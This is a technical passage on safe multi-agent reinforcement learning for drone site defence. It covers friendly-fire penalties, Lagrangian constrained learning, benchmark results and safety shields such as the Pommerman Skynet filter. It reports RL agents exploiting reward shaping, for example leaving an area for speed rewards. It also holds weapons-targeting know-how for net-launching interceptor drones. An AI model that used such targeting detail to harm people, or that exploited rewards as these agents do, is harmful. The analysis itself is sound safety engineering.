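Other rewards can also offset a penalty. When Selmonaj and colleagues trained a policy for escaping, one version gave agents 0.1 points for every step they spent at high speed and far from opponents. Fifty such steps offset the 5-point penalty for leaving the area, and these agents did leave it more often.

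### Penalties for risk, and agents that avoid everyone

A designer can also penalise the risk of hitting a teammate rather than the hit itself. *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (Li and Zhao, 2026) trained one to three small robots to chase an opponent and aim a laser at it. The robots lost 10 points whenever a teammate entered the firing zone, the same penalty as for hitting an obstacle. Such moments should be more common than hits on teammates, so they give the algorithm more examples to learn from.

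However, the robots could apply this lesson only to their steering, because a fixed rule controlled the laser. The rule fired it whenever the opponent was close enough and near the centre of the camera image and, as Li and Zhao describe it, does not check for teammates. A robot could learn to keep its teammates out of the firing zone, but not to hold fire when one was in it.

The training method may have further weakened the effect of the penalties. Li and Zhao first trained a "teacher" policy that received everyone's exact position, then trained a "student" policy, which received only camera images, to copy the teacher's movements. The student hit obstacles in 36% of trials, compared with 10% for the teacher. The penalties applied only to the teacher, so in the student's training, a steering error that endangered a teammate counted no more than a harmless error of the same size. Li and Zhao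 report laser hits and collisions with obstacles, but not how often a teammate was in the firing zone, so their results can't be used to judge how well the penalty worked. A designer who trains agents this way should measure the harm again after training the student.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the site-defence example. Its drones learn to catch a fast target in nets without flying into each other. Mild penalties for collisions between teammates slowed the learning of good spacing, so the designers made each collision end the episode and added a large penalty. Ending the episode takes away the reward the agents could still have earned, which is a lot at the start but almost nothing near the end. Without a large enough penalty, ending the episode may even benefit these drones, because they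 lose points for being far from their target and a collision would save them from further losses.

Agents can also reduce harm by keeping away from everyone. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, built a game in which agents have to stay inside a shrinking safe zone. In one version, two agents each gained a point for every step they survived, and the game ended when only one was left, so killing the opponent stopped the survivor from earning more points. These agents learned to stop attacking when the other was within reach. In another version, the game continued until both were dead, and the agents almost always attacked an opponent within reach, although the reward gave them no clear reason to.

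When Fanti divided four agents into two teams, the agents often scattered to different corners of the map, sometimes leaving the safe zone to do so. Fanti suggests they had learned that standing near other agents was dangerous. Teammates could not hurt each other in this game, so this behavior is not evidence about friendly fire. But it does show that agents may have a low harm count because they avoid all contact, rather than because they can tell whom to spare.

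Agents in the battle simulator *TABX* (2026) showed a similar tendency. Deducting a point for a defeat often made them avoid combat, so the simulator counts a tie as a defeat for the learning team. That remedy would be risky with bystanders present, because it penalizes agents for draws that result from caution.

### How constrained learning finds the price

The usual form of constrained learning starts from a formula called the Lagrangian. For the site-defence team, it is

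$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda_T,\lambda_B) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda_T\big(J_T(\pi)-d_T\big) - \lambda_B\big(J_B(\pi)-d_B\big)$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_T$ and $J_B$ are the expected numbers of teammates and bystanders hit per episode, and $d_T$ and $d_B$ are the budgets for those hits. The nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_B$ are the penalties per hit. The algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize $\mathcal{L}$ and the multipliers to minimize it. While the agents exceed a budget, raising its multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$, so the algorithm keeps raising that penalty until the policy changes enough to meet the budget.

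Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policy.
2. The algorithm measures the average reward and the average of each cost.
3. It adjusts the policy slightly, so that actions that did well after paying for their harm become more likely.
4. It updates each multiplier according to how far the agents are over or under budget.

For harm to bystanders, the fourth step is

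$$\lambda_B \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_B + \eta\,(\hat J_B - d_B)\big)$$

where $\hat J_B$ is the measured average and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The third step uses advantages, which are estimates of how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. The algorithm estimates one advantage for the reward and one for each cost, then combines them:

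$$A = A_R - \lambda_T A_T - \lambda_B A_B$$

Suppose a launch is expected to stop 0.4 more intruders and hit 0.1 more neutral drones than usual. At $\lambda_B = 3$ the combined advantage is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the algorithm makes such launches more likely. At $\lambda_B = 6$ it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the algorithm makes them less likely.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) uses this combination to train agents that defend a computer network. It has separate multipliers for downtime, disruption by firewall changes, and restoring machines that were already healthy. The penalty for downtime keeps rising while downtime is above its limit, so the agents cannot make up for too much downtime by stopping more attacks, as they can under the single score of CAGE 4.

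An example shows how the penalty and the policy affect each other. Suppose the site-defence team may hit at most 0.5 neutral drones per episode of 100 contacts. To keep the numbers simple, the team has only four rules to choose from, and errors in repeated pictures are independent.

| Rule | Intruders stopped | Neutral drones hit | Score at $\lambda_B=3$ | Score at $\lambda_B=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
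| Net every silent contact | 60 | 10 | 30 | −30 |
| Net it after one "intruder" picture | 54 | 1 | 51 | 45 |
| Net it after two "intruder" pictures | 48.6 | 0.1 | 48.3 | 47.7 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts with $\lambda_B = 0$, so the agents net every silent contact. They hit 10 neutral drones per episode, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the multiplier jumps to 0.95, which is enough to make them take one picture. They now hit one neutral drone per episode, which is still double the budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.05 per round. After about a hundred rounds it passes 6, and the agents start taking two pictures. That puts them under budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.04 per round until taking a single picture gives a higher return again.

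From then on, the agents alternate, taking one picture in four of every nine rounds and two pictures in the other five. The average is exactly 0.5 hits, but the team is at double its budget in the four one-picture rounds. If training happens to stop in one of those rounds, the designer gets a policy that breaks the constraint, even though the average over training meets it. It is safer to save several copies of the policy and test each one over many new episodes. A policy can also mix the two rules at random in the right proportion, which stops about 51 intruders and stays on budget.

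Starting with a penalty of zero, rather than a large fixed penalty, lets the agents learn to stop intruders before the penalty for mistakes gets high. But they also do most of their harm at the start of training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### Constrained policy optimisation and teams

Constrained policy optimisation, which researchers introduced for single agents in 2017, tries to respect the budget at every update. Zheng and colleagues describe the small problem it solves each time. If $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the numbers that define the policy, the algorithm solves

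$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ predict how the change will affect reward and cost, and $c$ is the present cost minus the budget. The last condition limits how far the policy's behaviour can move in one update, because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. $H$ measures that movement and $\delta$ is the limit. The algorithm still puts a weight on harm, but it recalculates the weight at every update instead of adjusting it slowly.

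If no change meets both conditions, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Suppose a team hits 0.6 neutral drones per episode, the budget is 0.5, and one update can lower the hit rate by at most 0.04. Two recovery steps bring the rate to 0.52. A single update can then bring it within budget, so the algorithm again looks for the change that most improves the reward while meeting both conditions.

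When several agents update at the same time, they can together exceed a safety limit that each would meet alone. If the remaining budget allows one more risky launch per episode and four agents each use that allowance, the team makes four more. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced MACPO, which deals with this by updating the agents one after another, so that each takes account of the earlier agents' changes. The same paper introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses multipliers and a simpler limit on the size of each update. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to implement and usually needs less computing time, but gives no hard guarantee of safety.

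### What the newest experiments found

Both methods are still the standard baselines, and their record is mixed. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues compared them with MAPPO, which has no constraint, and with their own method, SafeDiSTL, which divides a shared cost among agents according to each one's influence. The table shows the results for three robots pushing a load past one obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

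| Method | Reached the goal | Kept clear of the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 76% | 10% | 9% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 34% | 33% | 7% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42% | 82% | 36% |

The team trained with MACPO failed at the task entirely and was no safer than the team trained without a constraint. The team trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian was safer, but so much less effective that it completed the task safely slightly less often than the unconstrained team. A designer who looked only at the violation rate would miss this.

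Zheng and colleagues also tested their cost formula with the cost divided equally among the robots. The robots then did both in 0.2% or 5.6% of episodes, depending on how the algorithm updated the multiplier. Most of the improvement in this task therefore came from dividing the cost according to influence. This did not help in a traffic simulation where agents had to keep a city centre from filling up. With an equal division, the agents completed 79% as many trips as the unconstrained team, compared with 71% for SafeDiSTL, and both versions almost always stayed within the limit. Dividing the cost according to influence probably matters most when one agent has to act differently from the rest, as when one robot must push sideways.

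Early success at meeting a limit can mislead, as *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows. In its three tasks, several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot, which must not move too fast. After a million training steps, MACPO met the limit in all three tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian in two, but both earned very little reward because the robots had hardly learned to move. After ten million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit in all three tasks and MACPO in only one. The paper's own method learns partly from a model of the environment that it builds itself. In one task, it stayed within the limit and earned more reward after a million steps than the older methods did after ten million. In the other two tasks, it exceeded the limit.

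*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent its own budget and multiplier. The agents share their multipliers and the details of their policies only with their neighbours, and estimate the rest. This could suit allies who want to train together without showing everyone how their systems decide. The researchers tested the method on a wireless network where 25 transmitters shared 16 access points and each had a limit on how often it could transmit. Over 16 training runs, it delivered more packets than two earlier methods. All three started over the limit, and the new method was the first to get within it.

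These experiments show that a team can learn to respect a shared limit. None of them had an opponent, so they don't show that a team would still respect the limit when competing against one.

### What the theory guarantees

The Lagrangian method assumes strong duality, which means that with the right multiplier it can match the best result the budget allows. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is less secure for a team whose members decide separately. For example, two agents may need to take turns launching at doubtful contacts, but without a shared signal they will sometimes both launch and sometimes both wait. The same study also varies the multiplier after training and measures reward and cost at each value, without retraining. This does not depend on finding the perfect multiplier, and a designer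 could use the resulting curve to show how many more intruders would get through under a stricter budget.

The 2021 paper proves that, in an ideal version of MACPO, reward never falls and the constraint holds at every update. Zheng and colleagues point out that the working version relies on samples and approximations, so it cannot guarantee that every episode stays within the limit. In the ten-million-step results, MACPO broke two of the three limits.

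Dai and colleagues prove only that, with enough training, their method comes close to a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve the Lagrangian. They say this does not mean the policy meets its constraints, and they leave proving that it does to future work.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would limit only the average harm, not the harm in any one episode.

### What happens during training

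Multipliers tend to swing during training. *TRIDENT* (2026) reports that agents routinely take unsafe actions while the multipliers settle. In one run of the robot study, the agents exceeded their limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps before coming back under it. Such a swing hurts nobody in a simulator, where it matters mainly for choosing which copy to keep, but it would rule out training in real airspace. *TRIDENT* instead uses a Lyapunov constraint, which requires every update to bring the policy closer to the safe region.

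The swings get worse when a designer sets a limit for every state instead of one for the whole episode, because each state then needs its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate these multipliers. The ordinary update caused severe swings, which the researchers reduced by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. This penalty takes effect as soon as a violation appears, while the multiplier is still adjusting.

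Small choices about the multiplier can matter as much as the choice of method. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, four agents had to reach a goal without losing radio contact. When training divided a cost charged at every step equally and updated the multiplier with a fixed step size, the agents stayed in contact in 90% of episodes but reached the goal in only 13%. When Adam, a common optimisation method, set the step size instead, they stayed in contact in 12% and reached the goal in 61%. A designer should therefore report how the multiplier was set and repeat the training several times.

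### Rare harms

A very small budget requires a very large multiplier. In the worked example, a budget of 0.01 neutral drones per episode would require a multiplier of about 486, because below that value launching after two pictures scores higher than never launching. Many algorithms cap the multiplier to keep training stable. With a cap of 50, the agents would keep hitting 0.1 neutral drones per episode, ten times the budget, however long they trained.

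The multiplier would also need about 53,000 rounds to climb from 6 to 486, because at two pictures the team is only 0.09 hits over budget and the multiplier would rise by just 0.009 per round. Zheng and colleagues divide the excess by the budget before updating the multiplier, which makes each step 100 times larger here and cuts the climb to about 530 rounds.

These figures assume that the algorithm uses the true rate of harm. Suppose the limit is 0.01 teammates hit per episode, a team hits exactly that many, and the algorithm measures the rate over batches of 100 episodes. About 37% of batches will contain no hits, and after each of these the algorithm will lower the penalty per hit, although the team is already at the limit. Even a team at three times the limit will have no hits in about 5% of batches. The algorithm needs some 10,000 episodes to estimate a rate of 0.01 to within about 20%.

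The policy has the same difficulty, since it cannot learn to avoid a harm it has never caused. Dai and colleagues assume that every state and every action has a nonzero chance of occurring during training. This assumption is common in proofs, but a simulator may never produce a case where a friendly drone malfunctions just as an agent's receiver fails.

The designer can stage rare situations more often in training and weight the harm measured in them to match their real frequency. If a fault occurs in one real episode in 1,000 and the designer stages it in one in 10, each hit in those episodes should count as a hundredth of a hit toward the budget. The agents then get a hundred times as many examples without distorting the measured average. For harms that would be intolerable even once, the designer can also set a separate budget for the fault episodes, so that good results in ordinary episodes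 cannot offset them.

### When opponents change

The right multiplier depends on what the opponents do. Suppose they send twice as many intruders while the number of neutral drones stays the same. Taking a second picture now lets 10.8 more intruders through instead of 5.4, so the agents will take it only if the multiplier is above 12. If the multiplier is still 6, they go back to one picture and hit twice as many neutral drones as the budget allows, until about 120 more rounds of training have raised the multiplier enough.

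Self-play causes such changes constantly because the opponents are learning too. Selmonaj and colleagues made their opponents harder in five stages, from aircraft that hovered to earlier versions of the agents. But they compared the friendly-fire penalties only at the third stage, against scripted opponents. The extra draws might not appear against opponents that had learned to exploit caution.

The multiplier stops adjusting once training ends, so the agents keep the behavior they learned under its final value. If conditions then change, the amount of harm changes too. To prepare for this, designers can train against varied opponents and set a separate limit on harm for each kind, so that low harm against easy opponents cannot offset high harm against difficult ones. This still covers only the opponents used in training. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*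 (2026) examines deliberate attacks on teams trained with constraints, which are a harder test than measuring average harm.

### Which causes of harm training can address

Penalties and constrained learning change what an agent learns to avoid, but they cannot give it information that its sensors and teammates do not supply. The table applies this distinction to the six causes of harm.

| Cause | What training can change | What the designer must supply |
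|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | The agent looks again before a doubtful launch | Realistic sensor errors, and costs based on true identities |
| Degraded sensing | The agent stops treating silence as proof when its equipment is faulty | Frequent faults in training, and an input for the state of the equipment |
| Lost shared picture | The agent reports more carefully and stays in contact | Dropped messages, unfamiliar teammates, and a cost for false reports |
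| Time pressure | The agent no longer gains by hurrying | A price of harm that outweighs the cost of delay |
| Rule gap | The agent avoids the harms on the list | A cost for every harm that matters |
| Spillover | The agent waits for a safer moment or angle | The positions of everyone whom the effect could reach |

The experiments support some rows much better than others. Air combat and laser tag both concern spillover, but only the air-combat study reports that friendly fire fell. The radio-contact task concerns the lost shared picture, but even SafeDiSTL kept its agents in contact in only 55% of episodes. The case for time pressure rests on a calculation showing that an agent that loses a tenth of a point by checking will still check if a mistake would lose it enough points.

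Misidentification is the most serious gap in these studies, because it appears in almost every well-documented incident. None of them gave agents contacts whose identity was uncertain and then counted how many teammates or bystanders the agents hit. Constrained learning should help, since a larger penalty for such hits makes an agent require more certainty before it launches. But if a classifier gives a friendly drone a 99.9% probability of being an intruder, the agent will launch under almost any penalty the designer would choose.

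## Add a shield that blocks harmful actions

Constrained learning limits only the average harm, so designers add a shield that checks every action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that break a safety rule. The shield can rule out one kind of harm altogether if its information is correct.

### How a shield is built

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding for learned agents. The designer supplies a model of what can follow each action and a safety rule stating what must never happen. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that could really happen.

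An algorithm then looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with $W_0$, all the states that do not themselves break the rule, and repeatedly removes those that offer no safe way on:

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \text{some action leads from } s \text{ only to states in } W_k\}$$

When a round removes no states, the remaining states are the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every state that could follow it lies in that region.

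Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. A level above 99 litres counts as too full. The highest safe level is therefore 97 litres if the valve must stay open for one more second, 95 for two seconds, and 93 for three. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, even if the tank is not yet too full.

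The shield must also look ahead before a launch in the site-defence example, because an agent cannot call back a net. Suppose a net takes three seconds to reach its target and must stay at least 10 metres from any friendly drone. Friendly drones fly at up to 20 metres per second, so one could cover 60 metres during the net's flight. The shield therefore has to block the launch if a friendly drone is within 70 metres of the target. If the drone's last position report is five seconds old, the drone may have moved another 100 metres since then. The distance then grows to 170 metres, and the area in which a friendly drone blocks the launch becomes almost six times as large.

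A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. The second kind also works with an agent that has already finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that such an agent rank its actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. This could be risky for the site-defence agents, because the next action might be a launch at some other doubtful contact. Replacing a blocked launch with "hold and keep watching" is more cautious.

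As long as the world behaves as the model allows, the shield always has a safe action available and never lets the agent break the rule. If the tank filled at 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the shield would no longer be guaranteed to prevent an overflow. Designers should therefore add an alarm for events that the model rules out.

### Central and factored shields for several agents

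Two actions that are each safe alone can be harmful together, as when two agents fly into the same gap. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding to such cases. Its central shield checks all agents' actions together. If the combination is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible, and training penalises the agents whose actions it changed.

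The drawback of a central shield is that it grows quickly as agents are added. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 combined actions, four have 625 and eight have 390,625. The number of combined states grows in the same way. In their grid worlds, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents.

Their factored shields divide the space into blocks, each with its own shield that checks only the agents inside it. An agent that wants to cross a border needs approval from the shields on both sides, or it stays where it is. The site-defence airspace could have similar sectors, with an added rule that both sectors' shields must approve a net fired from one into the other.

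In two tasks where four agents had to cross each other's paths, agents without shields collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other over 20,000 training episodes. Agents with factored shields never collided, but in the second task they earned less reward than agents without shields.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried to prevent collisions with penalties alone. As the penalty rose, agents took longer to reach their targets, and on two of the four maps some agents learned to give up on the targets. Even high penalties did not guarantee an end to collisions, as shields did. On three of the four maps, agents with a central shield also reached their targets in fewer steps than they did without one. But every agent in these experiments could observe all the others' positions, and nobody was trying to make them crash.

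### The Skynet filter in Pommerman

The bomb-laying game Pommerman comes closer to the problem of friendly fire. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, and agents in opposite corners form a team. On each step, an agent can move one cell, lay a bomb or stay put. A bomb explodes ten steps later, and its flames last two steps. The flames spread along the bomb's row and column, and their reach depends on the blast strength of the agent that laid the bomb. Blast strength starts at 2 and grows when the agent picks up certain items. Flames kill any agent they touch, including the one that laid the bomb and its teammate. Agents cannot communicate, and each sees only the part of the board within four cells of it.

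Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Skynet*, describe a team that came second among the learning agents in a 2018 contest. It consisted of two identical neural networks with a handwritten action filter, which removed dangerous actions before the network chose. The filter had four rules:

- do not move into a cell that will be in flames on the next step
- do not move into a cell from which there is no escape from a bomb
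- do not lay a bomb if the distance to the teammate is less than the two agents' combined blast strength
- do not lay a bomb while standing within reach of an earlier one

The distance to the teammate is the number of rows between the two agents plus the number of columns. At the start of a game both have a blast strength of 2, so the combined strength is 4. If the teammate is three cells away, the filter removes the option of laying a bomb, and the network chooses among the remaining moves. At four cells, the network may lay a bomb.

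The no-escape rule is a small version of the winning-region calculation, because it looks ahead using the bombs' timers, their reach and the walls. The teammate rule only measures the distance to the teammate when the agent lays the bomb. The filter and the network together took about 3 milliseconds per action, well under the contest limit of 100.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this type of filter affects learning. They calculated that an agent which lays a bomb in a typical starting position and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of dying in the blast. If it needs eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents, its chance of surviving them all is below 2%, so it almost never learns that bombs can win games. Without a filter, agents played 5,000 rounds of 80 games over five days and never beat opponents that stood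 still. With the filter, agents learned to beat these opponents, and the resulting team won 65% to 76% of its games against the game's standard scripted team.

This is good evidence that a filter can make learning possible, but it doesn't show that the teammate rule saves teammates, because the filter in this experiment protected only the agent itself. Neither study compares teammate deaths with and without a filter. Both also deducted half a point in training, one for a teammate's death and the other for killing a teammate, so a low death count alone would not show whether the filter or the penalty was responsible.

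### What the Skynet filter misses

The teammate rule blocks some harmless bombs and allows some deadly ones.

| Teammate's position | Rule's effect | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Three cells away, behind a solid wall | Blocks the bomb | The wall would have stopped the flames |
| One cell away diagonally, and staying there | Blocks the bomb | The flames would have missed |
| Four cells away in the same row, walking closer | Allows the bomb | The teammate may be in the blast ten steps later |
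| Five cells away in the same row, when the agent's blast strength is 6 | Cannot apply, because the teammate is out of view | The flames reach the teammate |

The ten-step delay is the hardest part to fix. A teammate can move one cell per step, so even one that is ten cells away could walk into the blast area before the bomb explodes. No cell is more than ten steps from the centre of the board. A rule that guarded against every possible path would therefore ban all bombs at the centre while the teammate was alive, except when walls blocked the teammate's way.

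The Skynet team avoided such a ban because the teammate had the same filter, which kept it out of flames and dead ends. The agent laying the bomb only had to keep its distance from the teammate when it did so, and the teammate was responsible for staying safe over the next ten steps. This arrangement fails if the teammate cannot see the bomb or an opponent blocks its way out. It also fails if someone kicks the bomb, which the game allows, because the contest version of the filter treated moving bombs as stationary. A teammate with different software may not have such a filter.

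Information about the teammate's position can also be out of date. The Skynet network received a memory of what each hidden cell contained when the agent last saw it. If the filter relied on such a memory, it might measure the distance to a place the teammate had left long ago.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues treated hidden cells as walls. This is cautious when the agent is looking for its own escape route, because it never relies on a path that may not exist. It would be reckless in a rule that protects others, because the rule would assume that nobody is in the hidden cells. For a teammate rule, the cautious assumption is that any hidden cell the flames can reach may contain the teammate.

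The contest also used a version of the game that Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had not used in training or testing. In this version, the passages along the edge of the board suddenly turned into walls at certain times and killed any agent standing in them. None of the four rules covers these collapsing walls, so the filter could allow a move into a deadly cell.

### Shields for agents that see only part of the state

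A more systematic way to handle hidden information is to track every state that fits what the agent has observed. An action counts as safe only if it is safe in all of those states. This is difficult because the number of possible sets of states grows quickly, from 1,023 with 10 states to over a million with 20.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the work of computing a shield by dividing a large problem into smaller ones. For example, they might divide a map into quarters and compute a shield for each. Each partial shield also covers the states just across the border, so it can block a step that would be fatal on the other side. The agent may take only actions that all the partial shields allow.

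The tests used four kinds of grid task, including one where the agent evades a faster robot and one where it has to intercept a robot before the robot escapes. Agents with compositional shields never broke the safety rule, while agents without a shield broke it 3,153 times on average during learning and 1,023 times afterwards. The agents with compositional shields also succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 25% for those without a shield.

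For a maze with 257 states, dividing the problem cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. The largest model that the undivided method solved had 10,368 states, and the largest listed for the compositional method had 49,235, about five times as many. This is a smaller gain than the abstract reports, which is safety in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other methods can handle.

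Tracking possibilities works well for positions but badly for identities. The site-defence agents can seldom rule out that a silent contact is friendly, so a shield that allows only actions that are safe in every possible case would block almost every launch. It would block a launch whether the chance that the contact is friendly was 2% or 60%.

In a multi-agent system, each agent observes something different. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents an algorithm that splits a central shield into one shield per agent, so that the agents don't need to communicate while acting. The algorithm starts from one safe combination of actions and allows each agent more actions only if every resulting combination is safe.

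Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, add memory to these local shields. Each shield tracks which overall situations are still consistent with what its agent has observed. This helps even when agents see nothing. Two blind agents on a small grid can pass each other safely if their shields follow a common timetable, but a shield without memory cannot follow one because it has no record of which step it is on.

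Yang and Yoshida compared two such shields on small grids. The strict shield applies one rule to every situation, and the permissive shield has a separate branch for each combination of observations the agents might have. The agents chose at random among the actions their shields allowed. The table shows the results on a four-by-four grid. Without shields, random agents on this grid collided in 73% of runs with two agents and 97% of runs with three.

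| Agents and how far they see | Reached targets, strict shield | Reached targets, permissive shield | No safe action, permissive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, two cells | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Two agents, one cell | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Two agents, blind | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| Three agents, two cells | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| Three agents, one cell | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither shield allowed any collisions, so collision counts alone cannot distinguish them. The strict shield prevented collisions mostly by keeping the agents where they were. The permissive shield let them move, but when their vision was poor, it often could not guarantee that any action was safe. With three agents, extending their vision from one cell to two reduced these failures from 41% to 2%. Better sensing can therefore make a shield both less restrictive and more reliable.

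### Contracts between teammates

Local shields block too much when each must allow for anything a teammate might do. Suppose two agents must not both enter a corridor. If neither shield can rule out the other agent entering, both have to forbid entry, and the corridor stays empty. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. If one shield guarantees that its agent will stay out, the other shield can let its own agent in.

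A set of such promises could be circular, with each agent safe only because the others are. Before training, an algorithm therefore checks that the promises together guarantee the safety rule for the whole team, and that each agent always has at least one action that keeps them all. Only contracts that pass go into a library. During training, a second algorithm tries these contracts, switching only between episodes, and favours those under which the team earns more reward.

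In one of their six test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The safety rule requires the runner to always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary local shields have to account for the possibility that a door holder walks away, so they keep the runner from entering any door. The runner can cross under a contract that commits the holders to staying on their plates.

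In three of the six tasks, including this one, ordinary local shields cannot enforce the safety rule without such promises or a more cautious rule. In the other three, teams with contracts earned more reward than teams with ordinary local shields, and nearly as much as teams under central control. But contracts have to be searched for. In a task where cars follow each other in a line, the algorithm considered 12,001 candidates and certified 22.

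All six tasks involve only two or three learning agents, which cooperate and face no opponents. The guarantee also depends on every teammate having a shield that enforces the limits the others rely on. In the site-defence example, one agent could safely launch into a corridor if the other agents' shields kept them out of it, but a friendly drone with a human pilot has no such shield, so the launching agent must assume that drone could go anywhere.

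### Allowing a small risk

Since an agent can seldom be certain who a contact is, a shield on launches has to accept some risk. A probabilistic shield allows an action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\max_{\text{opponent}}\ \min_{\text{agent}}\ P(\text{harm}\mid s,a)\le\delta$$

The left side is the probability of harm if, from then on, the agent plays as safely as it can and the opponent tries to make harm as likely as possible. The designer chooses the limit $\delta$.

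*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that builds shields of this kind for small grid worlds. In one of them, an adversary chases the agent. The software derives the model from the game automatically and calculates the worst case once, before training starts. The agent can then concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid capture. This shows that a shield can account for an opponent, but there is only one learning agent and the harm is its own capture, so the example doesn't test whether such a shield protects teammates or bystanders.

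In the site-defence example, $\delta = 0.05$ again gives the decision threshold of 0.95. Moving the threshold into a shield keeps it in force even if the policy has learned to launch by default.

This limit applies to each launch separately, so the shield should also keep the teammate and bystander tallies and block further doubtful launches once either tally reaches its budget.

For continuous movement, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger, and the controller must satisfy

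$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the agent may approach the edge. Suppose that $h$ is an agent's distance from a friendly drone minus 10 metres, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. At a distance of 30 metres, the gap may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. At 14 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, and at 10 metres the gap may not shrink at all. This suits steering, where small corrections add up. A launch is a single decision that the agent cannot correct afterwards, so it needs the kind of look-ahead described for the net. The method also requires that the agent can move fast enough. If the friendly drone flies towards the agent at 20 metres per second and the agent can only retreat at 15, no steering command will keep the distance.

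### A guarantee about labels

All of these shields depend on accurate inputs. If the identification system labels a friendly drone as an intruder, a shield that protects friendly drones allows the launch against that drone and logs no violation.

Suppose the site-defence agents try to net every contact and the shield blocks any launch at a contact that has answered a friendly query. The table shows how many wrongful hits remain per 100 contacts in the normal case.

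| State of the equipment | Friendly drones hit | Neutral drones hit | Times the agents break the shield's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends answer 95% of queries | 1.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Friends answer 60% | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| The agents' receivers are dead | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The agents never break the rule, even when the shield protects nobody. The rule also doesn't protect neutral drones, which never answer. It lists the contacts that the agents must spare, so they may attack any contact missing from the list. A safer rule lists the conditions for a launch, such as a working receiver, a recent camera picture and no friendly drone that might be nearby, so that missing data blocks the launch instead of permitting it.

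The Gettysburg's crew had tagged the two returning jets "unknown", so a shield that forbade shots at contacts tagged "friendly" would have allowed both shots. A shield that required positive evidence of an enemy might have blocked them, but only if that evidence came from something other than the crew's conclusion that the jets were missiles.

Likewise, if a learned agent's policy and shield rely on the same classifier, the shield cannot catch the classifier's mistakes. The shield needs independent evidence, such as flight plans or a count of friendly drones that have not yet returned.

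### When no action is safe, and when too many are blocked

A shield can run out of safe actions because its model was wrong, because an agent starts outside the winning region, or because the agent sees too little, as in Yang and Yoshida's experiment. Holding fire always satisfies a rule that covers only harm done by the agents' own nets, but rules can also conflict, as with the malfunctioning friendly drone that flies at people. When no action satisfies every rule, the shield should break the one the designer ranked least important and alert an operator.

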